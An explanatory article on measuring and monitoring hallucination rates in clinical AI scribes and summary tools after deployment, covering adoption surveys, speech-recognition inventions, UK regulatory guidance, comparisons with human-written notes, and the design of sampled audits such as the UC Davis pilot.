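# Monitoring hallucination rates in clinical generative AI tools after deployment

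## What clinical AI tools write and what a hallucination rate measures

Clinical generative AI tools draft medical documents, such as visit notes, discharge summaries and radiology reports, for a clinician to check and sign. Most use a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, which enables it to turn a conversation or a long chart into fluent prose. Occasionally that prose contains a hallucination, the common name for a statement that nothing in the conversation, chart or image supports. Monitoring after deployment aims to find out how often a tool produces hallucinations in daily use and how many of them stay in patients' records.

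### The tools and how widely hospitals use them

An AI scribe, which British health bodies call ambient voice technology, records a consultation and drafts the note from it. It can also draft a referral or a plain-language letter to the patient from the same recording. Discharge-summary tools condense the record of a hospital stay, and chart-summary tools condense a patient's record for a nurse taking over a shift or a clinic taking over the patient's care. In radiology, AI tools draft the written report from the image.

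US hospitals have adopted these tools very quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed survey responses from 2,203 hospitals, collected between April and October 2025. They found that 77% used generative AI, compared with 32% in 2024, and 73% used AI to document clinical encounters. Hospitals also used it to draft discharge summaries (34%) and to summarise charts for nursing handoff (33%) or for a patient's move to another care setting (26%). The survey had no separate item for drafting radiology reports. The closest item was help with interpreting medical images, at 55%, but Richwine and colleagues class that as predictive AI, which need not write any text.

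Physicians report lower figures. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February, found that 28% of physicians used AI to document visit notes, charts or billing codes, up from 21% in 2024, and 28% used it for chart summaries, up from 12%. The gap between 73% and 28% arises partly because a hospital can answer yes when only some of its departments have a scribe, while a physician reports only her own use. By November 2026 more than half of US physicians used AI daily, according to a survey reported in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026), but that figure includes searches of the medical literature.

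*Bringing AI-Powered Voice Technology to NHS Frontline Care* (Robinson, 2026) reported in July that NHS England Midlands had chosen the company Heidi as its only supplier of AI documentation. Health Innovation West Midlands' page for NHS buyers, *Ambient Voice Technology (AVT)*, was last revised in November 2026 and still describes the technology's impact on cost and safety as "not well understood".

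### One consultation, from audio to signed note

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies, divides the work of an AI scribe into five steps. A microphone captures the conversation. Speech-recognition software converts the audio into a transcript that labels who spoke. A language model, sometimes with access to the patient's chart, writes a draft note from the transcript. The clinician reviews and approves the draft, and the approved text enters the record.

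Cardiologists at OLVG, an Amsterdam hospital, use the scribe that comes with their record system, Epic. Meijer and de Jong (2026) describe the routine in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*. The doctor asks for consent, taps a phone that serves only as a microphone, and talks with the patient. A draft note appears on the desktop 15 to 60 seconds after the recording ends. The system deletes the audio after one week, so anyone monitoring the tool has seven days to compare the note with what people said. Other products keep recordings for longer or shorter periods.

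False statements can first enter during speech recognition. Meijer and de Jong saw the stomach drug pantoprazole transcribed as *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol as a remark that the patient was having no fun. A reader catches errors like these, but O'Kane and colleagues cite a worse case from orthodontics, in which an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day was transcribed as at least ten minutes. They also cite evidence that recognisers often omit or mistranscribe "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which may be the patient's only answer to a question.

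The standard measure of this stage is the word error rate, (S + D + I) / N, where S, D and I count the substituted, deleted and inserted words and N is the number of words in a correct transcript. Professional human transcribers score around 6%. All words are weighted equally, so omitting "not" raises the rate as much as omitting "the".

Scribe software can also attribute words to the wrong speaker. If it attributes a wife's remark about her own chest pain to her husband, his note will be false even though every word of the transcript is right. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) tested six commercial scribes on recordings of four simulated visits, with added interruptions, third speakers and nearby conversations. The extra voices made both transcripts and notes less accurate, and none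 of the six products was consistently free of errors.

The language model then summarises the transcript, selecting what is clinically relevant. It can add things at this stage too. *Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025) lists physical examinations that never took place and diagnoses that do not exist. In Amsterdam, a patient described a history of cancer, and the cardiology draft contained the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy". Ha and colleagues found that some scribes wrote excellent notes from slightly flawed transcripts and others did the reverse, so a good transcription score does not guarantee a good note.

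A scribe with access to the chart can also introduce errors from it. Meijer and de Jong value that access because the model can match a spoken "diuretic" to the prescription on file, furosemide 20 mg once daily. But if the chart still lists a drug that the patient stopped last month, the model can add it to today's note in the same way, even though nobody mentioned it. Discharge-summary and chart-summary tools usually have no audio, and their errors arise in retrieval and summarising.

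### Invented speech: the Whisper findings

The best-known evidence on the speech-recognition stage concerns Whisper, a model that OpenAI released in September 2022. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 audio clips, averaging about ten seconds, through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. The clips came from research interviews with people who have aphasia (a language disorder that often follows a stroke) and with a control group. Invented text tends to differ from run to run, so they selected clips whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the true text, then reviewed those transcripts by hand.

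In 187 clips (1.4%), Whisper added phrases or whole sentences that nobody had spoken. About 38% of the affected transcripts contained harmful material, such as violence or made-up names and health conditions. The true rate was probably higher, because the method misses any invented text that Whisper produced identically twice. The rate was 1.7% for clips from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group. Long stretches without speech made invented text more likely.

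Burke and Schellmann (2024) brought the problem to public notice that October in an Associated Press report, *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites their reporting that Nabla, a scribe built on Whisper, had transcribed more than 7 million medical visits. The 1.4% cannot be applied to those visits, because it is a share of ten-second interview clips and because a language model and a clinician come between a scribe's transcript and the record.

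The findings date from 2023, when Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable inventions in five rival services and took the problem to be specific to OpenAI. It no longer is. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that four newer recognisers, including Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, produced text for 25% to 36% of audio files that contained only noise. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured a rate of 87% for a later version of Whisper on clips without speech, and cut it to 27% by adjusting the model's internal activations. These are stress tests on audio with no speech at all, whereas a consultation is silent only for stretches, while the doctor examines or types. Rates of 87% and 1.4% can therefore both be accurate for closely related software.

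### What counts as an error, and what a rate is a share of

A hallucination, or fabrication, is a statement in the draft that its source does not support, whether or not the statement is true. If a patient misremembers the year of an operation and the draft repeats it, the draft is faithful. If the draft records clear lungs when nobody examined or mentioned them, that is a hallucination even if the lungs are clear. The result also depends on which source the reviewer checks. The ten-minute facemask in the orthodontic note matches the transcript, so a reviewer would have to play the audio to catch the error.

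An omission is a clinically relevant item in the source that the draft leaves out, such as a drug allergy the patient mentioned in passing. An accidental inclusion is something in the draft that someone did say but that does not belong there, such as a doctor's aside to a colleague about another patient's potassium level.

Errors do not always fit a single category. If the cardiologist in Amsterdam gave no advice about chemotherapy, that line is a hallucination by the definition above, but Topaz and colleagues separately classify misinterpretations, in which a tool misconstrues something that people did say. They put reported hallucination rates at around 1% to 3% and warn that the figures depend on how broadly each study defines the term. Health systems that audit notes, including UC Davis, create their own categories.

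A rate needs a numerator and a unit of count:

rate = units with at least one error / units checked

The unit of a hallucination rate may be a sentence, a note, a patient, a clinician or a product, and the choice of unit can change the rate more than the choice of tool does. For example, if 100 notes have 20 sentences each, and 20 of the notes contain a total of 30 false sentences, the rate is 1.5% of sentences but 20% of notes. Omissions need a different unit from hallucinations because omitted items are absent from the note. O'Kane and colleagues therefore cite hallucinations as 1.47% of the sentences in notes and omissions as 3.45% of the sentences in transcripts. Reviewers rated 44% of those hallucinations and 16.7% of the omissions as serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or management if nobody corrected them. Kaiser Permanente, which provides a scribe to more than 25,000 clinicians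 and pharmacists, has found hallucinations to be "quite rare", according to KFF Health News. That description gives no numerator or unit, so it can't be compared with other rates.

It also matters when someone takes the count. The draft rate describes what the tool produces. The signed rate describes what remains once the clinician has approved the note, and it depends on both of them:

signed rate = draft rate × (1 − share of errors the clinician removes) + errors the clinician adds

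A low signed rate can result from a good tool or from careful review of a poor tool's drafts. For notes produced by speech recognition, O'Kane and colleagues cite a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review. Review may not be as effective for a language model's drafts. A garbled word is often obvious, as Koenecke and colleagues point out with "orchestra violence" for "orchestra violins", but an invented sentence may read well.

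### Why a test before purchase does not settle the later rate

A trial before purchase is still worth running. *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* describes a health system that expected to choose a well-established vendor but found in clinical testing that a lesser-known one did better. But a trial measures one version of a product used by one group of users, and both change. The resulting change in the tool's error rate over time is called drift.

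Updates are the most obvious cause of change in a tool's hallucination rate. OpenAI updated Whisper in late November 2023, and on 11 December Koenecke and colleagues re-ran the 187 clips that had produced invented text in the spring. Only 12 still did. Chance cannot explain the drop, because their totals imply that 125 of the 187 clips had produced invented text in both spring runs. They also re-ran 250 clips drawn at random from the full set and found one new hallucination. A rate measured in May would therefore have been far too high by the end of December. This update reduced hallucinations, but a later one could increase them, and a hospital that relied on its old test would have no way to tell.

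Hospitals themselves change the tools. Clinicians can customise the templates that shape a note, and adding an "Examination" heading may give the model another place to write findings that nobody spoke. Meijer and de Jong expect the next large gain to come from giving the model more of the structured record. That would change both the drafts and the source reviewers have to check them against.

The patients and clinicians using a tool also change. O'Kane and colleagues cite higher word error rates for Black patients than for white patients, for non-native speakers of English, and in noisy rooms with several speakers. A scribe that moves from a quiet cardiology clinic to an emergency department may therefore make more errors without any change in its software. Biro, Pines and colleagues (2026), in *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption*, note more generally that real-world performance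 varies greatly between clinical settings, and they separate a tool's technical performance from its interface and from the system around it. Clinicians' reading habits are part of that system. Meijer and de Jong used to sign junior doctors' notes after a quick scan and found this unsafe with AI drafts. If a clinician reads every line in the first month but skims by the twelfth, the hallucination rate in signed notes rises while the rate in drafts stays the same.

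Someone has to keep measuring the hallucination rate after deployment, and there are five main approaches. The first relies on clinicians to read every draft and answer for what they sign. In the second, reviewers compare a sample of notes with their sources and estimate the rate from that. Radiologists have long reviewed one another's cases to learn from mistakes, and the third approach would extend this practice to AI-drafted text. The fourth would run software, often a second language model, over every note to flag sentences that the source does not support. As in drug safety, the fifth would have clinicians and patients report suspected errors to a body that looks for patterns across many hospitals.

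## The view that the clinician who signs is the main safeguard

The first approach keeps doctors responsible for their notes when AI drafts them, just as they were before. A false sentence in a draft harms nobody if the clinician deletes it, so on this view a hospital should care about the rate of hallucinations in signed notes and put its effort into getting clinicians to read drafts carefully.

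The case rests largely on what the clinician knows from being in the room. An auditor who hears no mention of the patient's lungs on a recording cannot tell whether the doctor listened to them without saying so, but the doctor can. The Amsterdam hospital deletes its audio after a week, and from then on only the clinician and others who were present can check the note against the visit. The clinician also reads every note before a colleague relies on it, whereas an auditor reads only a sample.

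The clinician who signs is also responsible for the note. In *AI scribe tools are missing essential non-verbal cues*, Medical Protection, which supports doctors in legal and disciplinary cases, advises its members that they are responsible for making sure a scribe's notes accurately reflect the consultation and leave out nothing relevant. A doctor who will have to answer for an invented allergy has a good reason to look for it. Patients also seem to want human oversight. In the foreword to the *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), a report to the UK government, the chairs write that patients, carers and the public "consistently stressed" its importance.

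The argument is most convincing for a visit note that the doctor signs straight after the visit. It is weaker for a discharge summary, which condenses days of care by many people, because the doctor who signs it may have seen little of that care.

### The MHRA guidance of July 2026

The clearest official statement of this view comes from the UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* on 29 July 2026. The guidance explains which AI scribes count as medical devices in Great Britain. Every example it gives of a scribe that is not a medical device includes review by a clinician.

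A product is a medical device if its intended purpose is medical, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The intended purpose is the use that the manufacturer describes in the labelling, instructions and promotional material. A product does not become a device just because it contains a language model or is used in a hospital. The MHRA gives the example of software that summarises a meeting of clinical experts. The summary may help someone reach a clinical decision, but the software's purpose is still to document the meeting.

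In its guidance, the MHRA applies the test to nine hypothetical products. A scribe that transcribes a consultation (Example 1) or summarises it (Example 2) is not a device. A tool that drafts a discharge summary or letter is not a device either, even if it draws on the patient's record (Example 5). In each case a clinician reviews and edits the text, and the manufacturer does not intend the tool to add clinical suggestions. The MHRA also does not class tools as devices if they sort information into medication or problem lists, or suggest clinical codes for conditions someone named aloud.

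A scribe with an "insights" feature that suggests diagnoses is a device (Example 6), even if the screen carries a warning that the feature does not replace ordinary diagnosis. Example 7 has the same functions as Example 2 but is a device only because its manufacturer advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes".

Example 8 is also a device. It saves its text to the record without review, then decides which follow-up tests the patient needs and orders them. Because it does both, the example doesn't settle whether a scribe that only files notes without review is a device. The law firm Bristows, in *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)*, thinks it probably would be, since without a human check it is hard to call the product a mere administrative aid.

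A scribe sold only to summarise may write "suspected angina" when nobody mentioned it. The MHRA says that unintended outputs do not in themselves give a product a new intended purpose, so this error alone would not make the scribe a diagnostic product. The MHRA does expect manufacturers to treat hallucination as a known hazard and to reduce it through design or other protective measures before they turn to warnings, which it calls the lowest level of risk reduction. An on-screen reminder to check the draft is one of these warnings, yet the MHRA's whole non-device category assumes that clinicians check their drafts.

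The MHRA also has little power to enforce that expectation because, as Bristows points out, it has no jurisdiction over software that is not a medical device. The regulator might argue that a manufacturer who leaves a scribe's functions too open has implied a medical purpose. Alternatively, a supplier that manages the risk badly might breach DCB0129, the NHS safety standard for digital products, and lose the right to sell to NHS organisations.

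Device law requires the manufacturer of a device to monitor its performance after sale and report serious incidents to the regulator, but it places no such duty on the makers of most scribes.

NHS England had previously required suppliers that wanted a place on its national registry to register their scribes as class I medical devices. In June 2025 the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, also advised GPs to check that any scribe they used had this registration, as Digital Health reported in *BMA warns GPs on the ‘substantial’ risks of AI scribing tools* (2025). Few products appear to have met that standard. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a survey of about 120 scribes, found that nine claimed class I status and definitively located only six of those on the MHRA's register. Class I is the lowest class and needs no certificate from an outside body, so the July guidance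 did not remove any independent test of accuracy. It mainly removed the manufacturer's duty to keep monitoring the product.

### Errors in notes that people write

AI drafts replace notes that people typed or dictated, which also contained errors. Supporters of this view argue that if the notes clinicians sign after using an AI scribe are no worse than the old ones, the tool needs no more surveillance than typing or dictation did.

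The most often cited figures for dictation are now dated. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that 144 physicians had dictated in 2016 at two US health organisations. Software transcribed each dictation, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared the text from each of these three stages with a careful transcript they had made from the recording. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change a reader's interpretation of the note and so affect the patient's future care.

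| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors, all notes | Notes with at least one such error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition draft | 7.4 | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 14.7% |
| Signed by the physician | 0.3 | 21 | 7.8% |

Transcriptionists account for most of the fall in the last column, which O'Kane and colleagues cite as the effect of human review. The transcriptionists cut clinically significant errors from 468 to 41, and the physicians then roughly halved the remainder. A professional had already missed those 41, so physicians might catch a larger share of the errors in a raw draft. But no transcriptionist checks an AI scribe's draft, and some of the physicians plainly did not read closely. One signed a note about a "grown mass" in a patient with a groin mass. Sixteen signed notes still contained the marks that transcriptionists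 had left for words they could not make out, and in three instances the missing word was clinically significant.

Half of the notes also waited more than 23 hours for a physician's signature after the transcriptionist returned them. By then the physician's memory of the visit may have faded, which would weaken the advantage of having been in the room.

Zhou and colleagues give a figure of 0.45 errors per 100 words for typed notes, from their own earlier study. All of these figures count words that differ from what the physician dictated or meant to type, so they are not hallucination rates. If a physician dictated a normal examination that never happened, the note would score as perfect.

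Studies that compare AI and human notes of the same visit address the question more directly. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, used recordings of 97 outpatient visits from October 2024. An AI scribe from Suki, the company where Palm works, wrote one note for each visit, and a specialist physician wrote another. Two reviewers scored both notes without knowing which one the AI had written. They found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. The AI notes were also wordier and slightly less accurate, but more thorough, and the reviewers preferred them more often (47% to 39%).

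The 20% figure means that zero errors is the wrong standard for a scribe, but it does not measure the error rate of a doctor who has just seen the patient. The physicians worked from recordings of visits they had not attended, so that they had the same information as the software, and a single physician wrote all the notes in each specialty. A doctor who attended the visit might make fewer errors, or more when writing up the last patient of a long clinic.

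A study from the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former US service members, had less favorable results for the software. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that Ashok Reddy and colleagues gave recordings of five simulated primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Blinded raters scored the human notes higher in every case. The largest gap was 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026).

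The scribes did especially badly on thoroughness, on which Suki's scribe had beaten the physicians. The recordings may explain part of the difference. Palm and colleagues excluded audio too poor to transcribe, while the veterans' study, according to NEJM Clinician, included accented speech, background noise and a visit in which both people wore masks. The veterans' study also tested 11 products, compared with one in Palm and colleagues' study.

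*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* comes closer to ordinary practice because it compared a scribe's notes with the clinicians' own notes of the same 18 appointments. The scribe's notes scored higher overall (37.06 against 34.6 out of 40) but slightly lower on accuracy (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5). Eighteen pairs are too few to be conclusive, but Palm and colleagues found the same pattern of fuller but slightly less accurate notes.

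In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated GP records, raters found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. They labelled only one of the 11 a hallucination. The AI had written that a doctor increased the dose of a diabetes drug "due to worsening control", but the record showed that the doctor did so because the patient tolerated the starting dose. The dose increase was real and the invented reason was plausible, so a clinician could easily sign the summary without noticing the error.

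Human notes are imperfect, and a good AI scribe in good conditions may come close to matching them. These comparisons cannot show that sign-off is sufficient, because they all score AI text before a clinician has corrected it.

### Industry's welcome and doctors' objections

techUK's *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026) welcomed the guidance on behalf of the British technology industry. The trade body regards most scribes as administrative tools and calls the earlier demand for device status "a cautionary, interim position". Its main argument is proportionality: a scribe and an algorithm that reads scans carry different risks, so the law should not impose identical requirements on them. NHS trusts that disagree can still make device status a condition of purchase. Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, expects the clearer line to speed the uptake of lower-risk tools and give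 clinicians more time with patients, as Health Business reported in *MHRA publishes guidance on ambient voice technology*.

The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for hospital doctors, disputes the word "administrative". In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* it calls scribes "inference machines", because they select which parts of a conversation are important enough to include. If a doctor later bases a diagnosis on the summary, the College argues, the software has in effect supported that decision. It also objects that similar products may face different rules because of how companies market them, and Examples 2 and 7 support this. The MHRA partly answers the objection in Example 6, where a disclaimer does not exempt a diagnostic feature from regulation. But a company that avoids both medical claims and diagnostic features can stay outside device regulation no matter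 how often its summaries are wrong.

The College also objects that, without a device framework to share responsibility, more of it falls on individual clinicians and trusts. NHS England similarly warns in its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* that a trust may be liable when no other party is, or when the supplier lacks enough cover, because the trust cannot delegate its duty of care to the patient.

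In BMJ's *AI scribes*, doctors and patient advocates say the ruling puts patients at risk. They complain that it relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. They also worry about lossy compression, in which the software discards sound it classes as unimportant before transcribing the rest. A doctor cannot tell from the draft what the software discarded, though she may remember what was said.

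Some in the industry share the concern about training. Tim Cooper, a GP and clinical safety officer at the scribe company Heidi, writes in *Logging the hazard* (2026), a sponsored article in Healthcare Today, that the safety control for scribes is a clinician reading carefully, "and almost nobody has been trained to do it". Cooper declares a commercial interest, and training is a remedy that falls to Heidi's customers rather than to Heidi. Still, the admission is striking because the company's product depends on that control.

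On 6 August, eight days after the guidance appeared, England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body announced an inquiry into scribes in hospitals. Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026) lists the inquiry's questions, which include how scribes have contributed or may contribute to harm and how people understand accountability for the tools' safety, both locally and nationally. The investigators expect to report in summer 2027. *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the government has accepted all 44 of the National Commission's recommendations. Cooper says these move towards continuous monitoring over a product's whole life, which he expects to expand the clinician's job.

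### What monitoring looks like on this view

If the clinician is the main safeguard, monitoring means making sure that clinicians can review the tool's output properly and that they do. A letter sent to NHS leaders on the day of the guidance, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), and co-signed by the MHRA's chief executive, says that users remain responsible for reviewing, validating and approving a scribe's output before anyone relies on it for care. It says boards should ensure that staff are trained in the tool's limitations, know that its output may be wrong, and understand how to report incidents. It also lists automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, as a risk for organisations to consider.

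Hospitals can document the review with an attestation, a statement at signing that the clinician has read and approved the text. This establishes who is accountable, but the record looks the same whether the clinician read for two minutes or two seconds. Sign-off protects patients only if clinicians catch the errors, and an attestation does not show whether they do.

Complaints and local incident reports reveal some of the errors that the signing clinician misses. A patient may object that a letter mentions an operation she never had, or a colleague may notice a drug that makes no sense. Each report can lead to a correction, but the number of reports is a poor guide to the hallucination rate. Five complaints about 10,000 notes could mean five false notes or five hundred, because many patients never see their notes and an invented normal finding gives nobody a reason to complain.

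A hospital therefore cannot estimate either the draft rate or the signed rate from training, attestation and complaints. NHS England also asks in the letter for contracts that let trusts monitor a scribe's performance, including when the supplier updates the AI model. In its guidance, it tells organisations to audit clinical documentation regularly and to collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

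## Auditing samples of notes

The second approach follows from NHS England's advice to audit documentation. A health system estimates its own hallucination rate by checking a sample of notes against their source. Staff could never check every note by hand. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single vendor's system drafts notes for more than a million visits a week. A few hundred notes can still give a useful estimate if they are chosen at random, because the precision of the estimate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on how many notes the hospital produces.

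The argument for auditing notes locally is that a hallucination rate from one hospital may not hold in another. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, a set of measures from the nonprofit Coalition for Health AI, therefore recommends that organisations set their thresholds against a local baseline. In Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows*, a researcher at the scribe company Suki says that more and more of its new customers run their own quality evaluations.

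### The steps of an audit

An audit starts with a written definition of an error, because the definition can change the result several-fold. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and used AI models to review the notes. When they replaced a strict review instruction with a lenient one on a fifth of the notes, changing nothing else, the share of suspected errors confirmed on review rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

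Human reviewers need rules for borderline cases too. Two of the three scribes recorded what patients said in telephone consultations as physical findings, as if the doctor had examined them. One reviewer might count that as a hallucination and another as a formatting fault, so the hospital has to decide how to classify such cases before anyone starts counting.

The auditors then list every note that the tool drafted in the period and draw from the list at random. Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026), in *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, propose auditing clinicians' consultations from scribe transcripts, and much of their design also suits an audit of the scribe. They recommend random sampling within groups of visits at different clinical risk, so that the sample includes enough high-risk visits to study. The overall rate must then weight each group by its share of all notes:

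overall rate = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + …

Here W is a group's share of all notes and p is the error rate in that group's sample. Suppose 10% of visits are high-risk, and reviewers find errors in 15 of 50 high-risk notes and 5 of 50 routine ones. The error rate in the combined sample is 20%, but the overall rate is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 10% = 12%. Hospitals may also review notes because something went wrong, and Abou Mrad and colleagues advise analysing such high-risk samples separately from the random one.

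Clinicians' comments cannot replace a random sample of notes for measuring error rates, because a physician may correct an error without reporting it. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed the comments that physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) left in a scribe's app. Only 467 of 50,123 visits had a comment. The comments came from 55 of 470 physicians, and one physician wrote 151 of them. A cluster of complaints about sleep medicine seems to reflect a single sleep specialist. Comments like these can still suggest where to look for errors.

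### Audio retention

A reviewer needs the recording or its transcript to check a visit note, but the vendor may already have deleted both. CHAI reports that some vendors delete audio immediately and others after about 90 days, while transcript retention ranges from seven days to indefinite. With only the transcript, a reviewer can detect a diagnosis that the language model invented but not a speech recognition error such as the ten-minute facemask, so an audit without audio measures only errors that arise after transcription.

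Early deletion also limits what a hospital can check later. Where audio is deleted after seven days, as in Amsterdam, auditors have to sample and review notes every week, because by the end of the month about three-quarters of the recordings would be gone. If staff learn in June that the vendor changed the model in April, they can't measure the hallucination rate before the change. A second reviewer also can't settle a dispute about what the patient said once the audio is gone.

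Hospitals have good reasons to delete recordings. European law gives special protection to health data, including recorded consultations, and in some jurisdictions lawyers may be able to obtain the transcript in a dispute. As a compromise, Misrai and colleagues suggest keeping the audio under restricted access until the clinician has validated the transcript, or for a short fixed period reserved for quality checks, then deleting it irreversibly and keeping a pseudonymised transcript. A hospital could further reduce the privacy risk by drawing its sample on the day of the visit and holding only those recordings until the reviewers finish.

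### Review, severity and repetition

To find hallucinations, a reviewer takes each statement in the note and looks for support in the source. To find omissions, she starts with the source and looks for information missing from the note. If the hospital has kept the draft, she can check both the draft and the signed note and calculate error rates for each.

Reviewers often disagree, so Misrai and colleagues want a second reviewer to examine disputed cases and a formal procedure for settling them. They also want reviewers to be able to answer "insufficient information". That answer would suit a note that records a normal lung examination nobody mentioned aloud.

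False alarms distort the result most when real errors are rare. If 1% of notes contain a hallucination, and a reviewer finds them all but also wrongly flags 3% of the clean notes, the measured rate will be about 4%.

An audit of signed notes also shows which clinicians missed errors. Misrai and colleagues therefore want a body outside line management to run the audits, findings to be kept separate from disciplinary processes, and clinicians to have the right to contest a finding before anyone records it.

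For each error, the reviewer rates the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. CHAI wants hospitals to decide in advance what share of signed notes may contain a clinically significant error and what they will do if an audit finds a higher share. A single error in a signed note that could cause moderate or severe harm should trigger a safety review. CHAI acknowledges that nobody has validated a universal threshold. It instead offers a reference point of 26.3% from simulated visits, but this is awkward to compare with a share of notes because it is an error rate for key elements of a visit.

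The hospital then repeats the audit, ideally after every change to the tool, though it may not know when the tool has changed. Fox and colleagues, for example, could not obtain a version number for any of their three scribes. CHAI recommends that hospitals record the model version and settings used for each visit.

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in a tool's text without waiting for reviewers. A program compares each new note with a reference set from before any change, which can contain as few as 30 notes. Before each new note arrives, the program picks a feature that it predicts has become more common, such as a long medication list, and bets imaginary money on it. The program wins the bet if the new note has more of that feature than the reference notes do on average.

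If nothing has changed, no betting strategy should win in the long run, so large winnings are evidence of a change. With the alarm set at 1,000 times a single stake, at least 1,000 notes should pass, on average, before a false alarm. The researchers tested the method on three datasets, one of them from a scribe in clinical use. Programs that revised their bets as notes came in detected changes sooner than programs with a fixed target. The alarm shows only that the text has changed, and a new paragraph style could set it off as easily as invented diagnoses. Reviewers can use it to decide when to draw an extra sample for an audit.

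### The UC Davis pilot

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit at UC Davis Health, a health system in northern California. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians who had volunteered for a pilot used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes. Most of the physicians worked in family or internal medicine. The project team asked each physician to rate 20 drafts, ten on each of two days. That would have produced 620 ratings, but despite repeated reminders the team received 356, covering 4.7% of the notes. The median physician rated 11.

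Physicians used an online form to report whether the draft contained an accidental inclusion, an omission, a hallucination, or bias that might lead to unfair treatment. They scored the severity of each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (potential serious and imminent harm if uncorrected). The form took a median of 38 seconds to fill in, and physicians usually did so on the day of the visit, a median of 3.9 hours afterwards.

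| Severity | Hallucinations | Omissions | Accidental inclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 14 | 12 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 17 | 7 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 12 |
| Notes affected, of 356 | 41 (11.5%) | 64 (18.0%) | 33 (9.3%) |

Physicians found bias in four more drafts. Omissions were more common than hallucinations (64 versus 41) but less often serious. Seven omissions scored 4 or 5 for severity, compared with nine hallucinations. Errors at severity 4 included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and a statement that the patient had diabetes. One draft contained a severity 5 error, an incorrect instruction to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. In all, 19 drafts (5.3%) contained at least one error at severity 4 or 5.

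The 11.5% figure probably leaves out some hallucinations. The form asked about "inaccurate" invented information, so a physician might not have counted an invented finding that happened to be true. The results also group severity 0 errors with notes that had no errors. One published example of a severity 0 error is advice on substance abuse that the clinician never gave.

Taylor and colleagues also combined the four ratings into a quality score out of 4, subtracting 0.2 for every point of severity. About two-thirds of the drafts scored the full 4.0, and 3.1% scored below 3. But a draft whose only fault is a hallucination of severity 5 scores 3.0, so it would fall outside that lowest group. A hospital that tracked only the average score could easily miss its most dangerous notes.

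The 356 ratings are not a random sample either. Physicians volunteered for the pilot and chose how many forms to complete. The measured rate may be too high if they were more likely to complete a form after seeing a bad draft, or too low if they missed plausible inventions. Physicians used the scribe for between 10 and 809 notes, but most rated roughly the same number, so a light user's drafts count for more than a heavy user's. No second reviewer checked the severity scores, and Taylor and colleagues leave comparison with recorded transcripts to later studies.

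### What 356 notes can show

Even if the 356 drafts had been a random sample, another 356 would have given a slightly different count. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty: it is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. For a rate like this one, statisticians often use the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

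With p = 41/356, n = 356 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from 8.6% to 15.3%. For the nine hallucinations at severity 4 or 5, it runs from 1.3% to 4.7%. If that range held across all 7,545 notes, about 100 to 360 drafts would contain a serious hallucination.

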